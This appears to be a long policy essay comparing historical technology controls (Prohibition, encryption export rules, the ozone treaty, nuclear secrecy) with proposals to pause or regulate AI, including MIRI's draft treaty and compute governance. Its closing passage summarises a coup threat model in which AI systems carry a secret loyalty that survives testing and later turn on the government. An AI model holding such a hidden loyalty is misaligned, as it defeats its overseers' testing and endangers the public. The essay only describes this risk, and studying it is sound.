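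A bigger limitation here is that the study deliberately left out industry-specific rules, including environmental ones. Its findings apply mainly to the paperwork for opening a shop and very little to testing medicines or licensing reactors. The study is good evidence that permits often fail to protect anyone, but it can't show that safety rules also fail.

Governments can also undo entry rules. Djankov's later survey, also called *The Regulation of Entry*, counts 193 reforms in 116 countries between 2003 and 2008, after the World Bank began including such rules in its *Doing Business* project.

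### Harm that nobody counts

Official secrecy clearly made some harms worse. The Atomic Energy Commission hid its experiments partly to avoid lawsuits, and Swedish members of parliament did not know that the NSA held part of the key to their messages. But some of the largest losses happened without secrecy. Most of the patients hurt by the drug lag could not see it, although the rules were public. The infant deaths that followed the repeal of Prohibition went unnoticed for decades, until economists compared neighbouring counties.

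Lost ideas are especially hard to count, because people can't list the books they never heard of. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (2014), by the economists Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin, estimates part of this loss by using records of about 800,000 translations to compare what publishers translated before and after communism collapsed in Eastern Europe. Translations from Western languages into those of the communist countries rose fourfold and soon approached Western European levels, while translations between the communist countries' languages fell by two thirds.

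Readers evidently wanted many of the books that their governments had kept out. The change was less complete in most of the former Soviet Union than in the satellite states and the Baltic countries. The fourfold increase measures the effect of communist rule as a whole, not of censorship alone, because publishers also became free to choose books that would sell and trade with the West opened up. Translations are also only a rough guide to what people learned, since they show what publishers printed.

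### Whom the police pursue

Enforcement often fell hardest on people who could not resist it. Prohibition agents and the Klan raided poor districts, and Iranian traders without a licence lost their livelihoods while larger firms bought access. In Brazil, by contrast, inspectors could easily raid big companies and public bodies, so these had to buy Brazilian computers, while individuals and small firms bought smuggled ones. One estimate put smuggled machines at 65 percent of the market by 1991.

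The ozone treaty and the order to Anthropic also targeted large companies. Enforcers seem to go where results are easiest to get. Officials can order firms to stop when only a few control the supply, but if millions of people are breaking the rule at home, the police have to choose whom to pursue, and prejudice and bribery matter most in those choices. Targeting a large firm does not protect its customers, though. Americans with asthma lost access to cheap inhalers.

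### What separates the better outcomes

Seven features might explain why some regimes turned out better than others: open rules, courts, a free press, a narrow target, few points of enforcement, good substitutes and a workable route to repeal. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, and there are only eight cases. The ozone phase-out had nearly all of them, so we can't tell from its success which ones mattered.

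Three features make a control less disruptive, whether or not it is a good idea: few points of enforcement, good substitutes and a narrow target. Few points of enforcement let governments phase out CFCs without searching people, but also let Iran disconnect the whole country and one American official shut down an AI model worldwide. Good substitutes made the end of CFCs nearly painless, but China's home-grown apps also made censorship easier to accept. A narrow target can be an industrial chemical or one critic's SIM card.

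Openness matters more for whose interests a control serves. Press coverage helps explain why Britain acted faster after Windscale than the Soviet Union did after Kyshtym, and why American beryllium workers got protection that uranium miners did not. But beryllium also made people ill sooner, so the effect of press coverage is hard to separate out. East Germany had no free press, yet it protected its uranium miners from radon before the United States did.

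Courts provided limited help. Uranium miners, downwinders and dying patients all lost their cases, and the case against the Anthropic order achieved nothing after the government backed down. But judges struck down Ohio's profit-making liquor courts in 1927, and Bernstein's case probably helped loosen the encryption rules, so a lawsuit can be useful even without a final judgment.

The legal route to repeal mattered, but less than might be expected. The Licensing Act would expire unless Parliament renewed it, so its opponents only had to prevent renewal. Prohibition's opponents needed three quarters of the states to ratify its repeal, yet both groups succeeded. An expiry date can also hurt outsiders when the law protects them, as it did people with radiation illnesses when their compensation programme closed in 2024.

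Rich allies helped to end both Prohibition and the encryption controls, and even the AIDS activists had some support inside the government. The miners had no such help. Powerful allies may therefore matter as much as anything on the list. This is a problem for anyone designing safeguards, because a law can create a right of appeal but can't provide powerful allies for the people it harms.

### Emergency powers

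The strongest argument for letting officials act without the usual checks is that speed saves lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, using data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They chose natural disasters rather than riots, which governments often help to cause. They scored each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and what it may then do, such as suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. Then they compared the number of deaths in disasters that affected similar numbers of people.

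More people died where constitutions gave the government more emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the difference in deaths. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall.

The study found no sign that the extra powers saved lives, which was the reason for granting them, but it also doesn't show that the powers themselves killed people. The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, and unused powers can't have hampered a rescue. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may just have governments that look after people badly.

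States of emergency may also damage democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. But political unrest could cause both the emergency and the erosion. In established democracies, emergencies declared after natural disasters have not been associated with democratic decline, but those declared over domestic conflicts and other man-made events have. The danger therefore seems to come from unrest, or from governments that use emergency powers against opponents, rather than from the emergency rules themselves.

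Some governments violate their own constitutions when they declare emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, about 13 percent. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did.

### When rulers block a technology

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that rulers may reject a useful technology because it can make them easier to overthrow, even though they could tax a richer country more heavily. Railways and factories create cities full of workers and a class of rich industrialists, and either group might want power. Those groups could promise to compensate the old elite, but nobody could hold them to the promise after they had taken over.

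In their model, a ruler either adopts a technology that multiplies the country's income by α or blocks it. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. They like higher incomes, so adopting wins support. But replacing a ruler is costly, and new technology tends to reduce that cost. The ruler adopts if

α × (chance of survival after adopting) ≥ (chance of survival after blocking).

A ruler who adopts the technology stays in power with probability ½ + μ, and one who blocks it does so with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), with both limited to between 0 and 1. μ is the advantage a ruler has from already being in power, and γ is how many times larger that advantage is when the technology is blocked. α − 1 is the extra income citizens could get by replacing the ruler with someone who would adopt the technology.

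Suppose the technology raises incomes by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and γ is 3:

| Ruler | μ | Survival if adopting | Survival if blocking | Adopting is worth | Blocking is worth | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly contested | 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| Somewhat secure | 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| Very secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

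A ruler who faces strong competition has to deliver growth or lose power, and a very secure ruler can collect the extra revenue without fear of losing power. A ruler between the two is safe only as long as nothing changes. With these numbers, rulers block the technology when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41. They are less likely to block it when it brings a bigger gain, and more likely to when they have other income that depends on holding power, such as rents from land.

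Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories in the nineteenth century because their rulers feared losing power. The landed elites of Britain and Germany felt secure enough to allow them, and American politicians faced too much competition to block them. By 1913, the United States had about six times as much industry per person as Russia. Fear of a foreign enemy can lead rulers to accept new technology, as it did in Russia after its defeat in the Crimean War.

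The model is elegant but hard to test, because nobody has measured μ for a nineteenth-century monarchy. Without a measurement, there is a risk of circular reasoning, in which a ruler's decision to block the railways is taken as proof that he felt threatened. The model also fits only some of the eight cases. Iran's government cut off the internet when it faced mass protests, much as the model would predict. China's government has encouraged a huge internet industry while filtering out the parts that threaten its rule, an option the model does not include. Prohibition and the ozone treaty had little to do with keeping anyone in power.

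The model also assumes that every new technology is good for society. It gives a reason why a frightened ruler might ban something useful, but no way to tell that ban from a sensible one on something dangerous. A government worried about its own survival might well make the same safety arguments as one worried about its citizens.

### Do crisis powers recede?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew in jumps during the twentieth century. In each great crisis it took on new powers, and afterwards it usually gave up only some of them. He calls this the *ratchet effect*. New agencies and legal precedents outlast the emergency, and people get used to the government doing more.

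Higgs thinks officials in a crisis prefer commands to spending because commands hide the cost. An army that drafts its soldiers can pay them less than one that has to attract volunteers, and the draftees' loss never appears in the budget. Controls on technology often hide losses in the same way. No government's accounts included the harm to patients who waited for a drug or to foreigners who got weak encryption.

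Other economists objected that crises are temporary exceptions to a long-term trend, that the theory does not fit every country, and that government spending often returns to its earlier path. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs replies that he means the scope and power of government as well as its spending. His example is the generation of lawyers and academics who worked in Washington during the Second World War, came to enjoy power and shaped American foreign policy for decades.

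That is a fair point about what spending figures miss, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a budget shrinks after a war, the theory's defenders can always point to a precedent or attitude that survived. The claim is easier to test if it concerns particular legal powers.

The American cases partly support Higgs on that test. Voters repealed Prohibition, but police still search cars under a Prohibition-era Supreme Court ruling from 1925. Congress opened atomic energy to private companies in 1954, but "restricted data" are still secret from the moment they are created. The government dropped most of its encryption controls in 2000 but kept the export laws, which it used against Anthropic in 2026. Congress has never taken back the main powers that the FDA gained after two disasters.

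But the repeals let Americans buy a drink legally in 1934 and publish encryption code in 2001, and for most people those freedoms mattered far more than the powers that remained. English printers never had to seek a licence again after 1695. Officials usually kept a method of enforcement that they could use for something else, rather than the original ban.

Some lasting powers are worth keeping. Few people would want to return to 1937, when a company could sell a medicine without first testing whether it was poisonous. Crises have also given outsiders new rights that are still in force. Thalidomide led to the rule that researchers must generally get patients' consent, and the AIDS epidemic led to faster approval of drugs for fatal diseases.

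## Whether the historical evidence carries over to AI

Governments often kept the new powers they gained from past controls after those controls ended, and the same might happen with a temporary control on AI. Some critics think no government could hold AI back for long without oppressive power, however good its intentions at the start.

### The police-state argument

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett worked this argument out in 2023. He had in mind an indefinite pause, meaning legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply to Barnett and others, quotes his conclusion that "we would need to create a worldwide police state" or the pause would eventually fail. He reached it in five steps:

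1. Governments would probably extend a short pause, because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe.
2. Training gets cheaper every year, so small groups could eventually build what only large companies can build now.
3. A country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, so some country would try.
4. Stopping everyone would take something like a world government, which could watch computers and keep researchers from sharing ideas.
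5. The distrust and corruption that such a regime created would outlast the pause.

Pauses sometimes become permanent. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 turned into a complete phase-out. But biologists who paused some genetic engineering in 1974 soon resumed it, and the American ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose an indefinite pause on AI.

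Barnett compared countries that would break a pause to tax havens, which survive even though most governments would like to close them. The motive is similar, but large countries have never treated tax havens as a threat to their existence, and they might treat a secret superintelligence project as one. As evidence of lasting damage, he pointed out that eastern Germans still vote for socialists more often than western Germans do. Political habits clearly last, but voting for a socialist is not a sign of distrust or corruption.

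Barnett opposed some controls but was sympathetic to licences for powerful AI and compulsory liability insurance. He also agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the evidence that one was imminent was too weak.

thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, objects to severe controls of any length. The essay's author, who had a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip exports, argues that slowing AI makes the world safer only if the method of slowing it adds less risk than it removes. Whoever controlled the world's computing power would be very powerful, because the controls would have to be strict and because everyone needs computers. Where democracy is already weakening, a leader could use that power to stay in office for good. A permanent tyranny might even be worse than extinction.

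That reasoning shows that there is a trade-off, but not how large it is. The essay's view that the controls are the greater danger is a personal judgement. The essay does accept milder measures, such as some export controls and rules that make chip sellers check who their customers are.

Milton Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, objects on more practical grounds that the United States, China, Russia and other powers would not trust each other to stop, would not want foreigners inspecting their best hardware, and would have strong reasons to cheat. The group argues that no coalition could force a large country to comply, and that an effective pause would involve systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

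A pause on AI that was failing might never lead to a police state, since most governments would sooner abandon the pause than accept a police state. But a failing control on AI could still do the same kind of damage as Prohibition, which filled the prisons without stopping Americans from drinking.

### Industries that stalled without tyranny

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that governments have often stalled a technology by ordinary means. The United States built no new nuclear power plants from 1978 until 2023 because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were unprofitable. The rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that this pause was coming might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship.

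The dates are more complicated than that, as AI Impacts admits in its notes. Builders started work on the Shearon Harris plant in 1978. They started the third reactor at Vogtle in 2013 and finished it in 2023. Other reactors opened in between, including one at Watts Bar that took from 1973 to 2016. So for about 35 years nobody started building a new plant. Existing reactors went on supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity, though in 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had forecast 56 percent by 2000.

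Regulation was one of several causes of the stall in nuclear power. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than expected, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. Because of the stall, power companies burned more coal than they would have otherwise, and the smoke killed people whose deaths nuclear regulators did not have to count.

Nuclear reactors are easy to stall because they cost billions of dollars, take years to build and can't be copied and carried around as software can. Regulators stalled them without searching homes or stopping physicists from publishing. The example is therefore good evidence that ordinary regulation could stall large data centres, but it is poor evidence about whether regulation could stop the spread of software.

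AI Impacts lists other technologies that governments or public opposition have held back, including deliberate cooling of the climate, vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose, and genetic modification of humans, which one researcher in China carried out before his arrest. Biological weapons are also on the list, although the Soviet Union kept developing them after signing a treaty against them. Like Geddes's fast-growing countries, these examples were chosen for their outcome, so they can't be used to estimate how often stalling works, but they do refute the claim that stalling always requires tyranny.

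AI's owners stand to gain more money and power than the owners of any of these technologies did. AI Impacts replied to this objection in 2023 that officials hear grand promises about many new technologies and can't know which to believe. That reply is weaker now that the NSA has used Anthropic's models and Anthropic is one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

Barnett and AI Impacts partly agree about how long regulation could pause AI. According to AI Impacts, Barnett accepted that ordinary regulation might pause it for fifty years, and most of the historical pauses have lasted about that long. They disagree about a pause of a thousand years, for which there is hardly any evidence. AI Impacts doubts that a police state would last that long either, unless each generation persuaded the next that it was worth keeping.

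### Chips, files and ideas

Advanced AI depends on hardware that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on this narrow supply chain. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

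Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find one with 100,000 top-end chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Trained models and training methods are another matter, because people can copy them:

| Target | Few large suppliers? | Easy to copy or make at home? | Useful to the state that enforces the rule? |
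| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Alcohol | No | Yes | Mainly as a source of tax |
| Enriched uranium | Yes | No | Yes |
| Encryption software | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI chips and data centres | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI models already online | No | Yes | Yes |
| Methods of training AI | No | Yes | Yes |

Limiting data centres is much like limiting ozone-depleting chemicals under the ozone treaty, except that a government will be tempted to keep some data centres for itself. Trying to take back a model that people have downloaded is more like US officials' attempt to stop the encryption program PGP from leaving the country.

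The narrow approach gets harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. It compares 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, with a home computer a fifth as fast as one H100.

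| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one home computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 200 years | 16,000 years |
| About 4 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 160 years |
| About 8 | 10²² | 1 week | 19 months |
| About 13 | 10²⁰ | 2 hours | 6 days |

The calculation ignores improvements in chips, which would shorten these times, and limits on a home computer's memory, which would lengthen them. The biggest uncertainty is the rate of progress in methods, which AI Impacts expects to slow dramatically under a long pause as money and talented people move elsewhere. But even at half the assumed rate, a rule that affects a few companies now would have to cover university laboratories within about sixteen years. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, mainly because they think monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

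AI chips also have far more uses than uranium does. As thedavidsj points out, inspectors can watch a nuclear power plant without watching anyone who uses its electricity. A data centre might be storing a hospital's records, rendering a film studio's effects or training a forbidden model. The essay's author spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

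As a partial answer, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could allow only slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections than running a finished one, so this limit would help to separate training from ordinary use without inspectors reading anyone's data. However, it would not distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones, and a new training method that worked over slow connections would defeat it.

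The hardest problem to solve may be that enforcers have their own uses for AI. Police had little reason to stockpile refrigerant, but they could use AI to sort through intercepted messages or recognise faces. A halt on new models would still let governments keep using existing ones for these purposes.

### From licences to a treaty

Many current American proposals would directly affect only a few companies. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reviews several ideas, including outside testing of unreleased models, security rules for training, and protection for employees who report dangers. Lorica is wary of new regulation but supports most of these. To avoid the conflict of interest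 that compromised credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, he would like testers to resemble Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and a long record of testing how products fail.

He is more doubtful about banning *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. It isn't clear whether the ban would cover a programmer who uses an AI assistant to speed up a training program. A vague definition would leave that decision to officials, and Judge Fletcher's main objection to the encryption rules was that they gave officials unlimited discretion.

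The bill from Sanders and Casar would require a federal agency to monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before release and that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as uninformed about AI.

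Sanders had already proposed a simpler control in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law on the dangers of AI. Inspectors could enforce it without looking inside anyone's computer, because the building sites are too large to hide. The burden would fall on everyone who needed the extra capacity, whatever they wanted it for.

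Sanders has also argued that the government should own half of the big AI companies, and Trump administration officials have discussed taking stakes in some of them. Adam Thierer opposes both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competing firms discover which ideas work, and that if the government owns part of an industry, officials will end up deciding which firms and products deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

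The Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of the uranium miners supports Thierer's warning. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's products. That is a good reason to keep regulators and owners separate, but a weaker argument against a regulator that has no stake in the companies it regulates.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes controls further down the supply chain: a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on buyers, limits on production, and chips that need a renewable licence to keep working. Better methods would soon make any fixed limit out of date, so a panel of experts would regularly revise it. This would let regulators widen the rules quickly, a power the plan needs but its critics fear.

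MIRI's draft treaty is the most complete plan for a halt. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. Its main limits are:

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, after seeing the code and data |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from special permissions |
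| Retraining an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in a monitored facility |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the computing that would trigger the FRONTIER Act, which regulates AI but does not ban it. Some models from before 2025 had already passed the ban's threshold. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the limit on chips would affect almost no private individuals but could affect a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

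The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many separate computers, and on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable. MIRI cites the "born secret" rule of 1946 as a precedent. Each country would set up or choose an agency to enforce the restrictions, and investigators would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. That is far fewer people than drank in the 1920s, but they could find it hard to leave, since the state would be interested in what they know.

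Under the treaty, countries could keep using existing models and could develop narrow tools, such as those for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. The training limits would apply to governments as well as companies, so the treaty is fairer in this respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But sensitive facilities could give foreign inspectors less physical access, which would presumably help military and intelligence sites. Only the United States and China would have a veto at first. Countries that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips, and as a last resort members could attack a site where someone was building superintelligence.

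Individuals would have little protection. The draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. MIRI's summary describes a way to settle disputes between countries and protection for whistleblowers, but no way for a researcher or company to appeal. National courts might hear appeals, though more reliably in some countries than in others.

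Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because as few as one to ten people could end up in control of a superintelligence. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries. But under their draft treaty, the detailed results of tests on new models are secret by default, and the director of the treaty body can change the training limits and the boundaries of banned research for thirty days without prior approval. Shared control would protect the American and Chinese governments from each other, but it would do much less to protect researchers in either country if their own government misused the new powers.

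The treaty MIRI drafted in 2025 may also be out of date, and one signed today would probably need wider surveillance. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before AI could do much AI research itself, because after that point governments would have to monitor how people used existing models, which is more invasive than monitoring training. Companies now use their own models to help develop the next ones. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president said on 3 September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

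Many Americans would like AI to slow down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. But people who want a slower pace may still object to inspectors, and their support may fade, as the initially broad support for Prohibition did.

### The nuclear analogy

MIRI modelled the opening of its draft on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other writers have borrowed from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 such works. Several propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most also stress the difficulties. Software spreads and changes much faster than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are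 not radioactive, and nothing in nuclear history quite matches the release of a trained model that anyone can copy.

Sophia Hatz, who wrote the review, argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and theories of deterrence can clarify how rivals might behave. This is a good defence of using the analogy to think about AI. The analogy is much less help in predicting whether an AI treaty would work, because nobody can rerun nuclear history with different rules.

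The comparison with nuclear treaties is mildly encouraging on inspections. One work in the review concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear ones if governments focused on chips and prepared early. Political agreement looks harder to reach. Another work argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. The United States and China do not yet share a similar view of AI.

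Several writers also note that AI has had no Hiroshima to create a shared sense of danger. World leaders did call for restraint at the United Nations in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, but asked for practical solutions. Speeches are much weaker evidence of governments' resolve than a willingness to admit inspectors would be.

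How an AI policy would affect ordinary people depends on which part of nuclear history it copies. The miners, downwinders and hospital patients were harmed by the American government's own weapons programme, not by the rules that kept other countries from having one. A genuine halt to AI development would involve no such programme. A secret government project to build advanced AI first, which some writers model on the Manhattan Project, could bring back the same urgency, secrecy and immunity from lawsuits.

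### A halt with nobody outside it

In several of the earlier cases, researchers could measure a control's effects only because another country or county had different rules. People could also get around some controls by turning to foreign companies and printers. A worldwide halt on AI would leave researchers with no such place for comparison, and it would remove both foreign competition and the option of turning to foreign suppliers.

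A halt to AI development would not last if it had gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The ozone treaty covers every country too, but scientists can still check its effects with air samples and simulations because they know which chemical reactions to look for. Nobody can simulate a medicine that an unbuilt AI would have discovered. A halt would also make it impossible to tell whether the halt was needed, since fifty years without superintelligence would look the same whether the halt had prevented a disaster or superintelligence would have been harmless.

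Governments would still have some evidence, because they could see how much good the permitted medical and scientific tools were doing and could relax the limits in small steps. Under MIRI's draft, members would review the agreement every three years, but either the United States or China could block any relaxation. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that time the others could make sure it was no longer able to build superintelligence, so leaving might not let a country test whether the halt was necessary.

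## Forming an expectation about an AI regime

People may never know whether a worldwide halt on AI was necessary, and the effects of even an ordinary law can take years to appear. Those who have to support or oppose a proposal therefore need to predict how it will turn out. They can start with how often comparable measures turned out well, then adjust for how the new one differs.

### Base rates from the pandemic

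The share of comparable cases with a given outcome is called a *base rate*. The eight cases can't supply one, because their outcomes influenced the choice of cases. The Covid-19 pandemic gives a fairer sample, since nearly every government faced the same emergency within a few months. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, scored the emergency measures of 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. They looked for seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including discrimination, abusive policing, restrictions on the press and rules with no time limit. Their counts for each country's worst quarter work out as follows:

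| | None | Minor | Moderate | Major | None or minor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 69 democracies | 12 | 22 | 21 | 14 | 49% |
| 75 other states | 1 | 8 | 36 | 30 | 12% |
| All 144 | 13 | 30 | 57 | 44 | 30% |

The answer varies fourfold with the comparison group, and it also depends on which quarter is used. In the last quarter alone, 83 of the 144 countries (58 percent) had no violations or only minor ones, which supports a more optimistic expectation than the worst quarter does.

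These figures are only a stand-in, probably a rough one, for a base rate of "benign", because they measure abuse and leave out whether the lockdowns did more good than harm. Lockdowns also affected everybody, while most American AI bills would directly affect a few companies.

There is no similar count for wartime controls, and the nearest evidence concerns terrorism. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) summarise their earlier finding that states of emergency declared after terrorist attacks generally brought much more repression. More attacks also followed, though governments may declare emergencies when they have good reason to expect more attacks.

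A relative risk gives a probability only if the starting risk is known. *Autocratization by Decree* finds that democracies are 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, which would turn a 4 percent risk into 7 percent, or a 20 percent risk into 35 percent.

### Updating on one feature

Suppose someone starts from 30 percent, the figure for all states, and then learns that a proposed AI regime would publish its rules and let courts review its decisions. Assume for illustration that 60 percent of benign regimes do both and 30 percent of the others do.

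Out of 100 regimes, 30 would be benign, and 18 of those would have published rules and court review. Of the other 70, 21 would also have them. So 18 of the 39 regimes with published rules and court review, or 46 percent, would be benign.

This calculation uses *Bayes' rule*. It is quicker to multiply the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the feature is among benign regimes than among the rest. Here the ratio is 60 ÷ 30 = 2, so odds of 30 to 70 become 60 to 70.

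The next table repeats the calculation for three starting points and three likelihood ratios. All the numbers are illustrative. The first two starting points are rounded from the pandemic figures, and the third, 10 percent for wartime, is a guess.

| Comparison group | Start | Review on paper only (ratio 1.2) | Working review (ratio 2) | Courts that often overrule the government (ratio 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
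| Democracies | 50% | 55% | 67% | 80% |
| All states | 30% | 34% | 46% | 63% |
| Wartime measures | 10% | 12% | 18% | 31% |

With these numbers, a peacetime democracy whose courts can review the rules only in theory still looks safer than a wartime regime with strong courts. So people who argue about the details of an appeals process may actually disagree about which past regimes to compare an AI regime to.

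An act of Congress passed after public hearings belongs mostly in the group of democracies, and a treaty that China would help enforce belongs in the group of all states. The June letter to Anthropic has more in common with wartime measures, because a cabinet secretary issued it without a hearing and justified it by the threat from foreign military intelligence. Someone who isn't sure which group fits can combine them. For example, weighting democracies at 50 percent, all states at 30 percent and wartime at 20 percent gives a starting figure of 36 percent, or 53 percent with working court review.

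The likelihood ratio is just as open to dispute. *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (Ríos-Figueroa and Staton 2014) compared 13 measures and found no strong, direct link between rules meant to make judges independent and judges who act independently. The table therefore gives review on paper a ratio of only 1.2. But working courts do seem to matter. *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression* (Hill and Jones 2014) found that few of the causes scholars usually cite help much to predict repression, though some features of a country's legal system do.

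During the pandemic, courts restrained the government in Lesotho but failed to do so in El Salvador. In April 2020 Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had dissolved parliament illegally. Parliament went back to work, and the country's violation score fell from 0.4 to 0.1 on a scale up to 1. El Salvador's courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele for encouraging arbitrary arrests. He ignored them, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges involved.

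Safeguards may also help least where people need them most. *Derogations* are formal notices that a state is temporarily suspending some of its human rights obligations. According to *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, derogations helped restrain abuse in stable countries, but not always in countries where democracy was already declining. The same ratio should therefore not apply to every row of the table.

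It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* cites research finding that countries with a stronger rule of law and freer elections were at less risk of democratic decline during the pandemic. The 50 percent figure for democracies therefore already includes part of the value of good courts. Five safeguards with a ratio of 2 each would raise a starting figure of 30 percent to 93 percent if they were independent, but they usually occur together, so the true figure would be much lower.

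### Benign compared with what?

The chance that a regime is benign means little unless we specify what would happen without it. For example, American drug approval looks excellent compared with the market of 1937, but much worse compared with a hypothetical agency that is equally careful and twice as fast.

In the United States at the end of 2026, the most likely alternative to a new AI law is the unpublished voluntary framework, together with a Commerce Department that can still send private letters under export law. A bill with many faults could improve on that. Opponents of an AI regime often compare it instead with a world in which companies build useful tools and nobody abuses them, while supporters often compare it with extinction.

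Over a longer period, the alternative to restricting AI also includes any effect unrestricted AI has on who holds power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, because concentrated access could give a few organisations too much authority and widespread access makes dangerous abilities harder to monitor.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

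Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to go along with it, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. They argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
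- Someone who builds AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that survives testing, so that military systems pass inspection and later turn on the government.
- A small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than people at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

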